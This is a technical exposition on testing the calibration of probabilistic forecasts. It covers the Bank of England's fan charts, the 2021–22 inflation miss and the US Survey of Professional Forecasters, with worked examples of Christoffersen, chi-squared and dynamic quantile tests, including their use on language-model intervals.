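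Elder and colleagues replied that nobody could yet explain the calm with confidence. It might have come from the new policy framework, in which case it could last, or from temporary factors. They also argued that a fan should include risks even if they don't materialise. People's expectations of inflation had stayed close to the target, for example, but a jump in prices could have dislodged them. This argument is sound in principle. A shock that arrives once a decade on average has nearly an even chance of not arriving in seven years, and fans that correctly allowed for it would then look too wide. But someone could defend almost any fan that is too wide in the same way, and a few years of data can't show whether the defence is true.

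Two-year outcomes near the centre could reflect successful policy as well as fan charts that were too wide. The central forecast two years ahead was usually close to the inflation target, and the Committee changed interest rates whenever inflation looked likely to miss it. Wallis concentrated on forecasts one year ahead partly because interest rates take more than a year to have much effect on inflation.

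A rival forecast gave some support to each side. Cogley, Morozov and Sargent's *Bayesian Fan Charts for U.K. Inflation* (2003) built a fan from a statistical model whose coefficients and volatility drift over time, so it could adapt as monetary policy changed. Using data to the end of 2002, the model gave a 41% probability that inflation would be below 2% a year later, compared with about 7% in the Bank's forecast. Inflation turned out to be 2.58%, close to the Bank's median of 2.78%. Elder and colleagues report that the fan in a later version of the paper was about half as wide as the Bank's, which supported the critics. But Cogley and colleagues also warned against assuming the current regime would last. They found that allowing for future change made little difference one or two years ahead and a good deal more at four or five, and that forecasters who ignored it would probably underestimate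 the risk of high inflation returning.

The Bank kept its rule. In May 2005, its fan chart for inflation two years ahead had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for its forecast errors since 1995 and 1.1 for its errors since 1985.

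## The fan charts in the financial crisis and the 2021–22 inflation

The calm before 2008 had made the Bank of England's fan charts look too wide. That year, inflation rose far above the range a 2005 chart would have covered, and the UK then went into its deepest recession since the Second World War. In the 2021–22 episode, inflation exceeded the Bank's forecast by more than 8 percentage points. Economists who tested the inflation fan charts on data from both episodes still found them relatively well calibrated overall.

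### The financial crisis

By 2008 the charts covered consumer price (CPI) inflation, which had a target of 2%. In May 2005 the Bank's inflation fan had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points two years ahead. A fan of that width centred on the target would have had a 90% band from about 1.2% to 2.8%. After jumps in oil and food prices, inflation averaged 4.8% in the third quarter of 2008, more than five standard deviations above the centre of such a fan. A year later it was about 1.5%.

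Output was even further from what anyone had forecast. In the second quarter of 2009, GDP was more than 5% lower than a year earlier. A fan centred on growth of 2.5% would have needed a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points to keep a 5% fall inside its 90% band.

Part of the Bank's forecast error after the financial crisis became apparent only years later, once the GDP figures had been revised. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Bank staff, compares the Bank's forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth with the first published figures and with those available three years later. Averaged over four quarters, the errors exceeded 1 percentage point only during the Covid pandemic when measured against the first figures, but also after the financial crisis when measured against the later ones. The same forecasts would therefore have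 looked much more accurate in 2009 than in 2012.

The crisis also affected later charts. Under the old ten-year rule, the errors of 2008–09 would have dropped out by about 2019, but the Bank had stopped using that rule by the time it commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, reports that the Bank based the initial width of the fans on all its errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020. The MPC then adjusted the width and skew by judgement. In the years before the review, it gave the inflation fans a considerable upward skew. It carried these settings over from one forecast to the next, so a judgement could last a long time.

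### Inflation at 11.1%

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return towards 2% by the end of 2023. It reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the largest error at 8.2 percentage points, in the fourth quarter of 2022, when inflation averaged 10.8%. Inflation did not return close to the August 2021 forecast until mid-2024.

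A symmetric fan would have needed a standard deviation of about 5 points to keep that outcome inside its 90% band, ten times the two-year standard deviation from 2005. Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, a normal distribution puts the chance of inflation that far above the centre at only about 2 in 100,000. Treating this as the worst of 80 quarters raises the chance to about 1 in 600, which is still strong evidence that the upper tail was too thin.

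A single quarter's outcome can therefore show that a fan is too narrow. A fan that is too wide is much harder to detect, because no single outcome near the centre is surprising.

The typical size of the errors, measured by root mean squared error, also rose. For inflation forecasts one year ahead, it went from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25, and for two years ahead it went from 0.6 to 4.9. Any rule that sets the fan's width from past errors would have made it too narrow in 2021 and would now make it much too wide if inflation stays calm. For example, the two-year figure for 2015–25 as a whole is 3.3 points, and a fan with that standard deviation, centred on the target, would have a 90% band from −3.4% to 7.4%.

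### How early the errors showed

Nobody could check a two-year forecast made in August 2021 until autumn 2023, but each new inflation figure can be compared with several earlier forecasts, including those made a quarter, a year and two years before. The table below compares the errors for two quarters with the usual spread of errors in 2014–18. The spreads and the late-2022 errors come from Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*. The late-2021 errors are the differences between actual inflation of 4.9% and the forecasts, which were 4.0% in August 2021 and close to the 2% target at longer ranges.

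| Forecast made | Standard deviation of errors, 2014–18 | Error for the fourth quarter of 2021 | Error for the fourth quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter earlier | 0.36 | +0.9 | −2.35 |
| One year earlier | 0.91 | about +3 | +7.35 |
| Two years earlier | 1.06 | about +3 | +8.80 |

At all three horizons, the errors for late 2021 were roughly two and a half to three times their usual spread. The last of these inflation figures came out in January 2022, nine months before the peak and a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. In the previous quarter, inflation had averaged 2.8%, which was not unusually far from the one-year and two-year forecasts near 2%. January 2022 was therefore about the earliest that quarterly figures could have clearly shown that something had changed, though they would not have shown that inflation was heading for 11%.

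The three errors come from forecasts made at different times. The two-year error came from a forecast made in November 2019, before the pandemic, so it revealed little about how the Bank was forecasting by 2022. The one-quarter error came from a recent forecast, but such errors can change sign quickly. In August 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 13.1% for the fourth quarter, partly because it had to assume that the government would do nothing about household energy bills. The government then capped them, and the forecast was more than 2 points too high, while the two-year forecast for the same quarter was almost 9 points too low. The Bank found that, for two-year forecasts made since August 2021, inflation was on average nearly 2 points higher than forecast. An analyst who watched only the one-quarter errors might have wrongly concluded that the Bank's inflation forecasts were now too high.

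Errors in long-range forecasts are also more strongly correlated from one quarter to the next. In Coroneo's data for 2019–23, the correlation between consecutive quarters' errors was 0.35 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.93 for forecasts two years ahead. As a rough rule, n errors with a correlation of ρ between neighbours hold about as much information about their average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent errors. The 20 quarters therefore gave about ten independent checks on the one-quarter forecasts and no more than one on the two-year forecasts.

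### The fluctuation test

In 2010 the econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test, which looks for changes in performance that a full-sample average can hide. They designed it to compare two forecasting methods whose relative accuracy might change over time, but it also works for the bias of a single forecaster. The analyst takes a window of m consecutive errors and calculates

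Fₜ = √m · (average error in the window ending at t) / σ

where σ is an estimate of the standard deviation of the errors that allows for correlation between them. The analyst then moves the window forward by one period, repeats the calculation, and continues to the end of the sample. If Fₜ is further from zero than a critical value in any window, the test rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased throughout.

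The critical value at the 5% level is 1.96 for a single window chosen in advance, but this is too lenient when there are many windows. With five independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Raising the critical value to 2.57 would reduce that to 5%, but the analyst also tests all the overlapping windows in between. For windows a fifth as long as the sample, Giacomini and Rossi's critical value is about 3.2. To be significant, the bias in a window therefore has to be about 1.6 times as large as in an ordinary test.

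Abiry and colleagues applied the test to the Bank's wage growth forecasts, using a window of 16 quarters. At one and two years ahead, the forecasts were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it. The average errors in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* show how much these opposite errors can offset each other in a full-sample average. A positive error means wages grew faster than forecast.

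| Wage growth forecast | 2015–19 | 2022–25 | 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Two years ahead | −0.8 | +3.1 | +1.1 |

The Bank at first tended to forecast too high, and then too low by a much larger margin. An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that it had a moderate tendency to forecast too low. Abiry and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change, including workers' resistance to real wage cuts and a tighter labour market.

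The window also delays detection of a change. Suppose the errors at two years ahead had jumped from −0.8 to +3.1. A year later, the window would contain 12 old errors and 4 new ones, with an average of (12 × −0.8 + 4 × 3.1)/16, or about 0.2. The bias would seem almost gone just as the forecasts became much worse. After two years the average would be 1.2, which still might not exceed the stricter critical value. A shorter window would show the change sooner, but its average would be noisier.

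The wage example tests only whether the central forecast was too high or too low. In 2013 Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan extended the approach to whole distributions. Their tests measure the same kind of gap as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but look for the largest gap across parts of the sample as well as levels of the PIT, with critical values that account for this search. Such a test can detect fans that were too wide for ten years and then too narrow for three, which a test of bias might miss. But it is meant to be run once on a finished sample. Rerunning it every quarter would bring back the false alarms, and avoiding them requires methods designed for continuous testing.

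### Bad luck or a bad model

A large error doesn't by itself show that a forecaster did anything wrong. The Bank's forecasts take several paths as given, including energy prices, interest rates and government policy. In August 2021 it assumed a wholesale gas price 77% below the actual price a year later.

Bank of England staff used an economic model to estimate what the August 2021 forecast would have been with actual energy prices instead of the assumed ones. This removed about 4 of the 8.2 points. They estimated that higher prices for other countries' exports explained almost 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions, and another 2 once they accounted for British prices responding faster and more strongly than assumed.

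The extra 2 of the 7 points come from a wrong assumption about how import costs feed into prices, which is an understandable fault in the model rather than bad luck. The energy estimate also depends on a model that the Bank improved after the surge, partly because of what it had learned from the surge. The model in use in 2021 might have predicted less inflation from the same gas prices. However, the Bank raised interest rates by 5.15 points when markets had expected 0.45, which held inflation down. Without that surprise, the error would have been larger.

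Bad luck is also a better excuse for the Bank's central forecast than for its fan chart, because a fan chart is supposed to allow for events that nobody can predict, such as a war. Even if the Bank had known energy prices in advance, its forecast would still have been off by about 4 percentage points. The fan would have needed a standard deviation of about 2.5 points to keep an error of that size inside its 90% band.

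The Bank's forecast errors after inflation peaked are harder to excuse. Energy prices and the other assumed paths explain little of the average error in its two-year inflation forecasts since mid-2021. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices fell by more than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The Bank thinks workers obtained higher wages to make up for higher prices, and that this pushed prices up again. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank's main forecasting models are also linear, so they can't represent firms and workers who behave differently once inflation is high. For GDP, the assumed paths explain most of the two-year forecast errors.

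### Forecasts that faced the same shocks

Another way to allow for bad luck is to compare the Bank with forecasters who had the same luck. The *Forecast Evaluation Report* does this for 2015–25 with three models and a survey of outside forecasters. The simplest model predicts inflation only from past inflation, the second is a statistical model of 20 economic variables, and the third is COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run without human judgement. For inflation one year ahead, the simplest model's typical error was 20% larger than the Bank's. The error was 10% larger for the 20-variable model and the outside forecasters, and about the same for COMPASS. At two and three years, COMPASS did slightly better than the Bank, and the others did about as well as the Bank.

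Coroneo reached a similar verdict with formal tests, though the result depends on how much weight large errors get. Judged by absolute errors, the Bank significantly outperformed a forecast of no change in inflation at every horizon in 2019–23. Its advantage was less clear with squared errors, which let a few quarters of 2022 dominate the result. She found no significant difference between the Bank and about 30 professional forecasters, except one year ahead under a score that penalised forecasting too high. Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that their accuracy had worsened to a similar degree.

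These comparisons make it unlikely that the Bank was unusually bad at forecasting. They are weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, because they can't reveal mistakes that all the forecasts shared. The statistical model and COMPASS used the Bank's assumed paths and near-term forecasts, so they shared some of its mistakes. The comparison also used the version of COMPASS with the improved treatment of energy. Coroneo notes that the outside forecasters may have relied on the same market expectations for interest rates. Bernanke allows that any faults in method may have been common to central banks in general.

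Abiry and colleagues cite some evidence that a different method would have helped. Jennifer Castle and others used successive forecast errors to detect breaks in the trend as they happened, and forecasts adjusted in this way could have been more accurate than the Bank's after the pandemic. The comparisons also cover only central forecasts, and a central bank can be as accurate as its peers on these and still publish a fan that is much too narrow.

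### Forecasters anchored to the calm decades

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, finds that most forecasters of US inflation in 2021 seem to have made the same mistake of learning from data in which high inflation was rare. Annualized monthly inflation averaged 6.9% that year. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.9%, and the Federal Reserve's projections averaged 3.8%, even though both include forecasts made late in the year, when much of the inflation had already happened.

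Stevanović starts with a simple model in which inflation in month t depends on inflation the month before and on random shocks:

yₜ = α + ρ · yₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θ · εₜ₋₁

Forecasts from this model drift towards α/(1 − ρ). Estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, α is 0.49 and ρ is 0.86, so the forecasts drift towards 3.5%. If the same equation is estimated only on data from 1973–80, when oil shocks drove prices up, α is 0.83 and ρ is 0.90, so the forecasts drift towards 8.3%. Starting from December 2020, the first version predicts average inflation of 3.5% for 2021 and the second predicts 6.2%.

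More sophisticated methods didn't solve the problem. Five machine-learning methods using about 128 economic indicators predicted 3.0% on average. A model that can switch between low- and high-inflation regimes predicted 3.3%, because the data up to December 2020 showed no sign that a switch had begun. A model whose coefficients change over time did worst, predicting 1.7%, because it had adapted to the unusually low inflation of 2020.

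The choice of the 1970s is the weak point. Stevanović reports using the analogy in May 2021, and argues that supply-chain disruption and rising oil prices already justified it in December 2020. The result doesn't depend on one exact set of dates, since 34 of 56 alternative windows gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, but all these windows come from the same episode. Oil prices also soared in the first half of 2008, and inflation then collapsed. Stevanović excludes 2008 as a precedent because weak demand drove that episode, but this distinction is easier to make afterwards. The Bank's fans had a similar gap in their data, since errors going back only to 2004 included nothing like the inflation of the 1970s.

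Older people seem to have drawn on their memories of that decade. In a survey of US households in February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0%, and the median respondent under 40 expected 3.0%. By mid-year the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group still expected less than 5%.

Stevanović then tried to reproduce this difference with language models. He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, both since superseded, the economic data available in January, April, July and October 2021 and asked for monthly inflation forecasts. Some prompts described an economist who had worked through the oil shocks of the 1970s, some described one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and some described no career. He ran each combination of model, date and prompt five times, which produced 120 sets of forecasts. On the January data, the "experienced" economist predicted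 average inflation of 3.87% for 2021 and the "young" one predicted 2.42%. The gap widened to 1.70 percentage points in April and shrank to 0.38 in October. The forecasts from prompts that described no career fell between the other two every time.

Both models had been trained on text that discussed what happened in 2021, so the accuracy of their forecasts proves little. Stevanović therefore looks only at the gap. If knowledge of the outcome raises both forecasts by the same amount λ, it cancels out:

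(experienced + λ) − (young + λ) = experienced − young

This assumes that the descriptions don't affect how much the models recall, but they might, because words such as "stagflation" and "OPEC embargo" are common in articles about the inflation of 2021. Stevanović replies that such an effect would stay constant, whereas the gap shrank as new data arrived, as it would if the "young" economist were learning from the data.

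But most of that shrinkage occurred because the forecasts are averages for the whole of 2021, and by October nine of the twelve months were already in the data. For the remaining three months, the experienced economist predicted 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The average gap for those months is 1.53 points, slightly more than the 1.45 points in January. Spread over twelve months, that three-month gap gives the reported 0.38 points. The two economists therefore disagreed about the future as much in October as in January, which weakens both the claim that the young one was learning and the reply to the objection about recall.

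The experiment shows that a short biography in the prompt can move a model's inflation forecast by about 1.5 points when the data are identical. It didn't collect probabilities or ranges, so it can't show whether the models' stated uncertainty would have reflected how uncertain 2021 was.

### How the fans could still pass

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the fans on forecasts from 2004 to early 2025, a period that includes both crises. They used newer tests of the PIT that allow for overlapping forecasts and for the unshaded tails of the published charts. One tests all the horizons together, in three versions that weight the horizons differently. The inflation fans passed all three versions at the 5% level, while the GDP fans passed only the version that gives most weight to short horizons.

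The fans were also compared with quantile regressions, which use indicators such as oil prices and financial conditions to estimate each percentile of future inflation or growth separately. The inflation fans were more accurate at nearly every horizon, except in the tails of the distribution three years ahead, where the regressions had a slight advantage. For GDP, the regressions were generally better in the tails.

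The inflation result is surprising given an error of 8 points, but a test of uniformity doesn't measure how far outside the fan an outcome falls. An outcome just above the 99th percentile and one 6 points higher both have a PIT close to 1. Suppose there are 80 quarterly outcomes over twenty years, and that 72 have evenly spread PITs while the 8 from a two-year surge have PITs near 1. The largest gap between the distribution of the PITs and the 45-degree line is about 0.10. With 80 independent outcomes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects calibration only if the gap reaches 0.15, and overlapping forecasts make the true threshold higher. The test would therefore not reject calibration over the twenty years, even though the forecasts failed completely for two of them.

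The pooled PITs may also look close to uniform because the fans were too wide in the calm years and too narrow in 2022. Typical inflation errors in 2015–19 were only 0.6 points at both one and two years ahead, while the width of the fans reflected the larger errors of the financial crisis. If so, the fans were calibrated on average over two decades but not conditionally calibrated, and somebody using the August 2021 chart needed it to be right for the following two years.

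### Whether to keep the charts

Bernanke recommended that the Bank abolish the fan charts. He based this on how the Bank made them and how little people used them, not on a test of their calibration. He accepted past forecast errors as a reasonable starting point for the width, but noted that they don't reflect changes in the economy or in how the Bank forecasts. The MPC's adjustments to the width and skew seemed to have little or no basis in data, so the charts gave "a false sense of precision". The Committee also didn't adjust the charts for different variables together, although a greater risk of high inflation ought to affect the unemployment chart too. Doing this properly would take hundreds of simulations for each forecast, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts.

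He proposed replacing them with a regular section on uncertainty, containing the record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones, a description of the main risks in words, and selected scenarios. A scenario is an estimate of what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose by 20%.

Coroneo agreed it was fair to question how the Bank constructed the charts, but argued that scenarios can't replace a distribution. Somebody has to choose which scenarios to publish, and the ones they leave out may matter. More risks also require more scenarios, until readers lose track. She recommended publishing both scenarios and a distribution, and pointed to statistical methods that produce distributions with less judgement. Aikman and colleagues take a similar view. They offer quantile regressions as a clearer foundation than the fan charts had, and as a reference for judging whether a set of scenarios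 covers the main risks. They warn that such regressions are only as good as the past data they use.

The choice affects how well anyone can check the Bank's uncertainty afterwards. A scenario published without a probability has no PIT and no coverage. Readers can see whether something like it happened, but not whether the Bank had judged its likelihood correctly. Bernanke's table of past errors implies a distribution only if readers assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and that assumption failed in 2021.

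By January 2026 the Bank had moved considerably closer to his approach. It used to present its published forecast as the Committee's "best collective judgement", and now describes it as a baseline that a majority of the MPC considers reasonable. The forecast is now one of several inputs to interest rate decisions, alongside scenarios such as those for persistent inflation prepared for the Bank's May and November 2025 reports. The Bank also plans more evaluations like the one it published in January 2026. That evaluation tests the most likely path for inflation, growth, wages and unemployment for accuracy, bias and efficient use of information, but doesn't test the probabilities around that path.

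## The US Survey of Professional Forecasters: testing whether misses cluster

The Bank of England's inflation fan charts passed a test that pooled twenty years of forecasts, even though they failed badly in two of those years. Econometricians test for this kind of failure by using the order of the misses as well as their number. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters suits these tests well because its records of inflation probabilities go back to 1968.

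### The survey's histograms

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys about 40 forecasters, most of them at banks, other financial firms and universities. It gives them a list of inflation ranges, called bins, and each forecaster divides 100% probability among the bins to form a histogram. The target is the rise in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces, from one calendar year's average to the next. They do this for the current year and the following one, so eight successive surveys cover each year's inflation. The first comes nearly two years before the end of the target year and the last less than a quarter before (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*).

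Analysts often average the individual histograms into one. The averaged histogram is wider than a typical forecaster's, because its variance is the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means. If each forecaster's histogram has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and their means have a standard deviation of 0.3, the averaged histogram has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.58.

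Forecasters may also have aims other than calibration. Clements and colleagues note that some might want the outcome to fall well within the range they called likely, which would lead them to report wide histograms. The survey publishes responses anonymously, which should weaken this motive.

### Wide on average

Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation*, found that the survey's forecasts generally overstated the chance of inflation falling far below expectations. In the later years of the data, they overstated the chance of a large surprise in either direction. The surprises were also correlated over time, although forecasters eventually adapted. Giving large surprises too much probability is underconfidence, but Clements and colleagues list this study among those that found overconfidence.

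Whether forecasters are overconfident or underconfident may also depend on how far ahead they forecast. Clements and colleagues cite earlier work by Clements, which found that the survey's forecasters were underconfident up to a year ahead and overconfident about the following year.

A more recent evaluation, *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022), covers 320 forecasts each of inflation and GDP growth from 1981 to 2022. It compares 80% intervals taken from the survey's average histograms with intervals based on the errors of the survey's point forecasts.

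| Variable | Source of the 80% intervals | Coverage | Average width (points) | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Survey histograms | 85.9% | 2.25 | 3.35 |
| Inflation | Past errors | 78.4% | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| GDP growth | Survey histograms | 85.9% | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| GDP growth | Past errors | 76.9% | 2.26 | 4.07 |

The survey's inflation intervals missed less often than the error-based intervals, but they were so much wider that they scored worse. The difference was statistically significant at four of the five shortest horizons. The comparison slightly favors the error-based intervals because Krüger and Plett estimated them from all the other years in the sample, including later years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

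The coverage figure alone is weaker evidence. The 320 inflation forecasts are for only 42 target years, and those for the same year share many of the same surprises. If all 320 were independent, calibrated 80% intervals would usually cover between 76% and 84% of outcomes, and the observed 85.9% would be too high. With 42 independent outcomes, the usual range would be 68% to 92%, which includes 85.9%.

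It is also hard to judge coverage in the pandemic years from the pooled figure, because forecasts for 2020–22 make up at most 24 of the 320. If the intervals had covered 90% of the other outcomes and missed all 24 of these, total coverage would still have been 83%. An analysis by the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that professional forecasters' average inflation errors were about three times larger in 2020–24 than before the pandemic.

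### How the questionnaire changes the answers

Part of the survey's stated uncertainty comes from the design of its questions. The inflation bins were 2 percentage points wide from 1981 to 1991, 1 point from 1992 to 2013, and half a point from 2014. If forecasters mapped their beliefs directly onto the bins, halving the bin width in 2014 should have roughly doubled the number of bins they used, from four to eight, but the number rose only to about five.

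In *Survey design and professional forecasters*, Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) estimated that narrowing the bins for the GDP deflator cut stated uncertainty by about a third. They compared the deflator with two other inflation measures whose bins stayed the same. Stated uncertainty about those two hardly changed, so a real fall in uncertainty is unlikely to explain the drop. Their estimates imply that stated uncertainty is proportional to the bin width raised to the power of 0.56. By that rule, a forecaster with unchanged beliefs would state about 2.2 times as much uncertainty with the bins of the 1980s as with those in use since 2014.

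The redesign alone could therefore produce clusters of misses, by making the intervals too wide in one decade and too narrow in another. It also complicates any long evaluation of the survey, including the one by Krüger and Plett. An analyst who asks a language model to spread its probability over preset ranges should vary the ranges before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Correct coverage with badly timed misses

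Suppose a forecaster publishes 90% intervals of constant width for 100 quarters, 80 of them calm and 20 turbulent. The standard deviation of the errors is three times as large in the turbulent quarters, in line with the change after 2020. If the errors are normal and the width gives 90% coverage overall, the intervals will cover 98% of the calm outcomes and only 57% of the turbulent ones. About nine of the ten misses will come in the turbulent quarters, when people most need the intervals.

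Errors in the central forecast can go unnoticed in a similar way. US inflation forecasts tended to be too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s and 1990s. Clements and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts passed a standard test of rationality, but failed when Rossi and Sekhposyan allowed for the direction of error to change over time.

### Christoffersen's three tests

Peter Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) sets out separate tests for the number of misses and their order. An outcome is a hit if it falls inside the forecast interval and a miss otherwise. If 90% intervals are conditionally calibrated, each has a 10% chance of missing, whatever happened before.

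The coverage test checks only the number of misses. Write α for the intended miss rate, n₁ for the number of misses, n₀ for the number of hits and p for the observed miss rate. The statistic is

LR(coverage) = 2 · [n₀ · ln((1 − p)/(1 − α)) + n₁ · ln(p/α)]

It is zero when the observed and intended rates are equal, and significant at the 5% level above 3.84.

The independence test asks whether a miss is more or less likely after another miss. It compares two descriptions of the data. One has a single miss rate p, and the other has a rate p₀ after a hit and a rate p₁ after a miss:

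LR(independence) = 2 · [log-likelihood with p₀ and p₁ − log-likelihood with p]

The critical value is again 3.84. The joint test adds the two statistics and has a critical value of 5.99 because it tests two restrictions.

Suppose 10 out of 100 intervals at 90% miss, in two runs of five, neither of them at the start or end. The coverage statistic is exactly 0. The 100 outcomes form 99 consecutive pairs:

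| | Next outcome: hit | Next outcome: miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 87 | 2 |
| After a miss | 2 | 8 |

The miss rate is 2.2% (2/89) after a hit and 80% (8/10) after a miss. The log-likelihood is −14.57 with these two rates and −32.40 with a single rate of 10/99. The independence statistic is 2 × (32.40 − 14.57), or about 36, far above 3.84. The joint statistic is also about 36, so the forecaster fails the joint test despite perfect coverage.

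The test compares each outcome only with the one before, so it could miss errors that recur every fourth quarter. It also needs care when forecasts overlap, because the forecaster may not have known the previous outcome when making the next forecast. For forecasts h periods ahead, Grob and colleagues therefore use a definition of calibration that includes only results at least h periods older than the outcome being forecast.

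### Contingency tables and exact probabilities

The likelihood-ratio statistics rely on an approximation that works in large samples. In *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, which uses the US survey and the Bank of England's fan charts as examples, Wallis recast Christoffersen's tests as ordinary chi-squared tests on tables like the one above. Each cell has an observed count O and a count E that would be expected if the rows and columns were unrelated:

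X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the example, 10 of the 99 pairs start with a miss and 10 end with one, so we would expect 10 × 10/99, or about 1, miss–miss pair, but there are 8. Adding the contributions from all four cells gives an X² of 59.9, above the same critical value of 3.84.

An expected count of 1 is too small for the approximation to be reliable, so Wallis also calculated exact p-values. Here, counting the possible orderings gives an exact answer. If the misses are independent, every way of placing 10 misses among 100 outcomes is equally likely. There are about 17.3 trillion ways, and only 36,946 of them put the misses into one or two runs, so the chance of this happening is about 1 in 470 million.

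Using exact probabilities matters more in small samples. Suppose 3 of 20 intervals miss, in a row in the middle of the sample. There are 1,140 ways to place three misses, and 18 of them are a single run, so the exact p-value is 18/1,140, or 0.016. The likelihood-ratio approximation gives 0.022 and the chi-squared approximation 0.008. With only two misses, the number expected from 20 calibrated 90% intervals, the p-value is 0.10 even if they are in a row. Five years of quarterly data may therefore be too short to reveal any clustering.

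Wallis also extended the tables to whole distributions. The analyst can divide each forecast distribution into four equally likely ranges and record which range the outcome fell in. A table comparing each outcome's range with the previous outcome's range can reveal a run of high outcomes, even if they were all inside the 90% interval.

The same four parts can be used to test calibration, and *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* splits the test statistic, X², into components that measure different faults. Suppose the four parts, from lowest to highest, contain 5, 15, 15 and 5 of 40 outcomes. The expected number in each is 10, so X² is 10. The lower and upper halves both contain 20 outcomes, so the component for bias is (20 − 20)²/40 = 0. The two middle parts contain 30 outcomes and the outer two contain 10, so the component for spread is (30 − 10)²/40 = 10. The whole discrepancy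 therefore comes from distributions that were too wide.

### The dynamic quantile test

The previous outcome is only one of many things that might predict a miss. In 2004 Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a more general check, the dynamic quantile test, for the loss limits that banks calculate on their trading. It also works for intervals. The analyst sets mₜ to 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, then runs the regression

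mₜ − α = b₀ + b₁ · x₁ₜ + b₂ · x₂ₜ + … + error

The x variables can be anything known before the outcome, such as earlier misses, the oil price, or the width of the interval itself. If the intervals are calibrated given those variables, nothing in the regression can predict a miss, and all the coefficients are zero. The test statistic is

DQ = Σ (fitted value)² / (α · (1 − α))

In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients, including b₀.

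With the previous miss as the only x variable, the regression reproduces the earlier example. The fitted value is the miss rate minus 10%, which is −0.078 after a hit and 0.70 after a miss. DQ is (89 × 0.078² + 10 × 0.70²)/0.09, or about 60, which exceeds the critical value of 5.99. The same method can test yes/no probabilities if the stated probability replaces α.

### Choosing what to condition on

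The test can detect only patterns that its variables describe. Suppose 10 of 100 intervals miss, but no two misses are adjacent. Christoffersen's independence statistic is then about 2.3, which is not significant. Now suppose all 10 misses fall in the 25 quarters that began just after a jump in the oil price. With an oil-price jump as the x variable, the fitted values are 0.30 in those quarters and −0.10 in the other 75. DQ is (25 × 0.30² + 75 × 0.10²)/0.09, or about 33, far above the critical value of 5.99.

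If intervals miss when inflation is either very high or very low, a straight-line regression of misses on inflation may show no relationship, because the effects at the two extremes cancel. Using inflation's distance from its average instead would reveal the pattern. Misses above and below the interval can also have different causes, so an analyst may want to test the two endpoints separately.

Testing many variables produces false alarms, just as trying many windows does in the fluctuation test. With 20 irrelevant and independent variables, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 variables would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.0025. Krüger and Plett used this correction when they compared the survey with error-based intervals at eight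 horizons.

Putting all 20 variables into one regression keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% in a large sample, but makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose one variable alone gives a DQ of 12, which is clearly significant. The other 19 would add about 19 on average, for a total of 31, which is below the new, higher critical value of 32.7. The large-sample approximation would also be poor with only ten misses. It's safer to choose a few variables before looking at the outcomes, or to search for patterns in half the data and test them on the other half.

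### Questions without an order

A language model may answer thousands of questions that have no natural order, and shuffling them would change the result of Christoffersen's independence test. The dynamic quantile test still works because its variables don't have to involve time. They can include the topic, the group of users asking, or the source of the question, such as an exam or a customer's message. They can also include the width of the model's interval, which needs no extra labels and can show whether the model misses more often when it appears most certain.

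Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 2,000 quantities and misses 200, so its overall coverage is exactly 90%. 1,500 of the quantities are about geography, where coverage is 95%, and 500 are prices, where it is 75%. The DQ statistic is (1,500 × 0.05² + 500 × 0.15²)/0.09, or 167, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99. For someone who uses the model only for prices, the intervals miss 25% of the time instead of 10%.

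Large samples make it easy to search through many groups. Five topics, four user groups and five languages give 100 combinations, and about five of them would fail a 5% test by chance even if the model were calibrated in every one.

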